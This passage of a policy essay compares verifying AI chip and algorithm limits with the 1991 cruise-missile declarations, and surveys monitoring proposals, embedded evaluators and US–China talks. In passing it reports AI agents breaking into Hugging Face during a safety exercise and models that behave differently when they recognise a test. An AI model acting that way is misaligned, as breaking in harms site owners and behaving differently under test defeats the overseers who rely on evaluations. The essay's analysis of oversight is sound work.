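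A better reason to expect a limit on chips to work is that it also restricts research. Developers have to test new methods, and small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other methods do better at large scale than small tests suggest. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at 10 to 50 times at large scale, while some improvements that depend on compute showed almost no benefit, or did harm, in small tests. A rival with few chips could run only small tests, so it might reject a method as important as the transformer because the results looked mediocre.

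If so, *g* would fall as the cap tightened, and the multipliers of 27 and 216 would be too high. The size of the effect depends on what is limited. A cap on the largest training run would still let a developer run thousands of medium-sized experiments, but a limit on the total number of chips would make it choose between experiments and training.

Running a finished model also takes chips, so a country with few chips can run few copies at once. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tighten this limit. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to such models was equivalent to using about ten times as much pre-training compute, though the models take much more computing power to run. A threshold on training compute does not cover that extra computing power, but a count of chips would include the hardware for it. Better methods loosen the limit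 because they also reduce the computing power needed to run models.

The comparison with launchers fails on algorithmic progress. A vertical launch cell holds one Tomahawk today, as it did in 1991, but an analyst who counts a rival's chips also needs to know how much the rival's algorithms have improved. At a constant rate within Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 times a year, they would improve by a factor of between 8 and 125,000 over three years.

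## Inspection and voluntary promises proposed for AI research, 2025–2026

An agreement that limits chips also needs some way of dealing with better AI methods, but a method may be a few lines of code, a way of filtering text, or an idea passed on in conversation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from earlier security agreements, still listed verification methods as a subject for future work. Researchers have since published detailed proposals, some for inspecting the code that runs on large groups of chips and some for prohibiting much of the research that leads to new methods.

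### Inspecting large computing jobs

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute, set out how one government could check whether another was following rules on its most powerful AI models. The checking government would have to establish four things:

1. The models that the other side declares, and their outputs, really came from the computation it describes.
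2. Those models, and the data and code behind them, meet the rules.
3. The declared jobs account for all the work done in known data centres.
4. The other side has no hidden data centres or large, scattered groups of chips.

A cheater would look for whichever of these was easiest to fake or evade, so the scheme is largely as effective as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six "layers" of verification, each of which would cover all four points.

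| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a log of what they run | Unsolved technical problems; untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared jobs add up to the total | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
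| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Third parties cannot easily confirm the findings |

The first three layers depend on technology that engineers have mostly not built or thoroughly tested. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around these layers until research advances much further. The other three need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

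Baker and colleagues use "code" to mean mainly the algorithms that train a model, including its architecture (the layout of its internal parts). Inspectors could therefore check compliance with a rule about methods, at least in a large training run. Ideally, the checks would show whether the code met the rule without revealing the code. Thomas Cochran proposed much the same kind of check for warheads in 1989.

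This would protect trade secrets, but the inspecting government would learn very little about how fast its rival's methods were improving. It might know that a training run had stayed below an agreed limit on computing power, but not whether the rival had used that power twice or twenty times as efficiently as the inspecting government's own developers. Baker and colleagues mention algorithms as something inspectors might hypothetically track instead, but they chose computing power, which has fewer other uses.

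Their scheme also covers only large jobs, those that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Checking smaller ones could mean intruding on small clusters and even home computers. Developers usually try out new methods in small experiments, so inspectors would normally see a method only after its developer had used it in a large training run.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also focuses on computing power. An ideal agreement might restrict dangerous AI directly, but researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to define such a restriction, so limits on training compute have to substitute for it. The report assumes strong political support for an agreement. It notes that cooperation may be unnecessary if export controls on chips and very good security around American models preserve the United States' lead. The Joint Staff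 had taken a similar view of the American lead in cruise missiles.

### Prohibiting the research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks could wipe out humanity. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building it until it can be done safely, which might take decades.

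The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The prohibition would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

The draft would also restrict research on algorithms, because better algorithms could keep raising capabilities despite the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues use the common estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP, the largest allowed without approval, could match a 10²⁴ FLOP run today after a little over four years. It would take about a year and a half at the rate of 20-fold a year that Scher has estimated for developers catching up with a known capability. Eventually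 ordinary home computers would be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery might come with little warning. Approaches other than deep learning, the technique behind current models, might need far fewer chips from the start.

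Governments would enforce the research ban through intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people probably have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, such as those on a whitelist, and would treat a new method as evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

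The whitelist is the most promising part of the scheme. It follows the same logic as Valerie Thomas's tags for cruise missiles. A shared list might also ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy, because inspectors can't steal methods that everyone already has. But companies would presumably first have to disclose the private methods they use now, or give them up.

The whitelist has the same main weakness as the tags, which would not have revealed missiles that never passed through a declared depot. A government could develop better methods in small experiments, keep them off the monitored chips, and use them after openly abandoning the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that their ways of detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones. They also acknowledge the concern that leaving existing chips in place would allow a quick breakout. They call restricting research "normally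 a bad idea", accept that verification might leak sensitive information, and say that the political will for their plan does not yet exist.

### Looking for signs of a new method

Tests of finished models provide the most direct evidence of better methods. If two models took the same amount of compute to train and one performs much better, its developer probably has better methods or data.

To judge how efficient a rival's methods are, though, an analyst has to know the compute as well as the score. If the rival secretly used twice the compute it declared, its methods are only half as efficient as they look. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites compute and training information as examples of details the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish.

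A rival can also hide its best model. Baker and colleagues point out that tests of public products would miss models in private use, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the tests and fake the results. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before outsiders can test it.

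Records of computing use are better evidence of what a laboratory is attempting than of what it has achieved. Thousands of small training runs might indicate that it was searching for new methods, but not whether it had found any.

Researchers working on a secret programme would know about it, so interviews and whistleblowers could expose it, as could intelligence. Coe and Vaynman's model gives a rough idea of how reliable these three sources would have to be. In the earlier example of a fast-moving secret programme, the chance of detection had to be at least 86 per cent. If each source independently had a 30 per cent chance of exposing the programme, their combined chance would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. Each would need a chance of nearly 50 per cent for the combined chance to reach 86 per cent.

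In practice the three sources would not be independent, because a programme that employed only a few loyal people could defeat all of them at once. For this reason, Baker and colleagues think staff-based checks would probably be unreliable against small-scale use of a powerful model. The same objection seems to apply to small-scale research.

A whistleblower's description of a secret method, unlike one of a secret missile, could give the other side the method itself if it were detailed enough to prove a violation. Baker and colleagues want whistleblowing to be narrow in scope and out of public view, which would limit the damage, but the foreign inspectors would still hear the description.

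### Evaluators inside the laboratories

American developers have begun to admit outsiders, though for a different purpose. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow AI development and promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. During a safety exercise that summer, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

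Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing what they cover.

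However, the evaluators cannot see model architecture, one of the first things anyone measuring algorithmic progress would want to see. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers, though it generally tries to share such details after an internal review if they matter enough. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

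Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that AI companies choose their own evaluators.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company may withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

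These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. If someone not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen.

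The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that Apollo's team will stay for four months and that Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Apollo Research had warned in September, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that such arrangements might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

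Longer visits might not reveal more about algorithmic progress. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and none of the four is assigned to measure how quickly the company's methods are improving. A foreign government would see only the published findings, which would leave out trade secrets. The visits could still be useful practice, since Baker and colleagues suggest voluntary commitments by companies as one way to pilot verification.

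### The White House Accord and Anthropic's own figure

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories). The one-page accord is voluntary. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

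Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or a single way of testing. The promises might become compulsory, since the accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

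Officials and companies met on 3 December to set deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will "aim" to meet by 31 January to review compliance.

None of the accord's four commitments limits computing power, research or new methods. The 1991 declarations did set a numerical limit, though it was too high to matter.

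In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Algorithmic progress may speed up if AI does more of the research, so a rival government could treat the figure as a hint of faster progress. But the figure does not measure the results of the work, so the government could not use it to work out how much more efficient Anthropic's methods had become.

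### Washington and Beijing

The accord and the evaluators' agreements bind mostly American companies dealing with other Americans, and they give China no promise it could rely on. The American and Chinese governments have opened their own talks on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first of these during trade consultations in the United States that September.

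Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month and agreed to further dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House expected the next meeting by November. It gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted.

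Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on when to notify each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites. Such rules would not require a laboratory to report the discovery of a better training method, because that is not an incident.

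In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that the dialogue between the US and China had begun and that they were establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That could help each side measure the other's progress, at least in released models, because a government can compare two models properly only by giving both the same tests.

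Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had argued that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

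### The promises of 2026 beside those of 1991

| | SLCM declarations, 1991 | White House Accord | Embedded evaluators | US–China dialogue | Anthropic's research figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | American and Soviet governments | Trump and six American companies | Anthropic and OpenAI, each with outside organisations | American and Chinese governments | Anthropic alone |
| Number promised | No more than 880 missiles | None | None | None | None; it reports 26% for August 2026 |
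| Reciprocity | Identical promises | Same commitments for every company | OpenAI promised to match Anthropic but offered less | Both governments take part | None |
| Information exchanged | Plans for the next five years; types of carrier | Auditors report to each company's board | Findings, with redactions | Incident warnings and testing practices, if plans go ahead | None exchanged; Anthropic publishes a percentage |
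| Checking | Satellites and other national means | Auditors whom each company hires | Evaluators whom each company chooses | No inspections | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
| Exit | No legal penalty; lapsed with START | Voluntary | OpenAI's first assessments are short pilots | No legal penalty | Anthropic can stop publishing |

In one respect the companies have accepted more than the two navies did, because METR's staff work inside Anthropic's offices, whereas the declarations provided for no inspectors. But METR works under a confidentiality agreement and is not Anthropic's adversary, so admitting its staff is much less risky than admitting a foreign government's inspectors would be. Even so, Anthropic still withholds its architecture.

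The comparison with SLCMs holds well on secrecy. AI companies fear that evaluators will pass their methods to competitors, much as the US Navy feared exposing its submarines' secrets. To find out whether a laboratory had made its training more efficient, an inspector would have to examine much of what the laboratory most wants to hide. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off therefore applies to AI research at least as strongly as it did to the missiles, and Baker and colleagues cite Coe and Vaynman in explaining why verification has to be confidential.

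Dual use is also a problem in both cases. A method that produces a better programming assistant may also produce a better tool for breaking into computers. Inspectors at sea would have been looking for a warhead, which gives off radiation, but no comparable sign distinguishes a dangerous training method from a harmless one, and often the same method will be both.

The comparison works less well for withdrawals. A missile is a physical object that needs a launcher, so an inspector can tag it and a president can order it ashore. A company that promised to stop using a research method would have nothing to put in storage, and its researchers would still know how the method worked and could start again on any suitable chips. Inspectors also could not confirm that a country lacked a method.

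A ceiling would also need a unit. Washington and Moscow both knew what 880 missiles meant, even though neither could count the other's. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary so widely that two honest governments could declare very different figures for the same improvement. They might do better to declare how much compute went into their best model and how it scored on an agreed test. Each government could check the other's score if it had access to the model, but it would have to take the compute figure on trust until the hardware that Baker and colleagues describe exists and works.

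Bush could withdraw the Tomahawks with a single order because they belonged to the navy. But companies own most of the important AI methods, and the US government would need to know what they were before it could promise anything about them.

Finally, inspection can help the side that is behind copy its rival. An inspector who understood a rival's training method could take it home for his own country's laboratories to use, whereas a Soviet inspector who counted the Tomahawks on a submarine would not have gained any missiles. Such leaks would narrow the gap between the two sides, which gives the leading side a good reason to refuse inspection.
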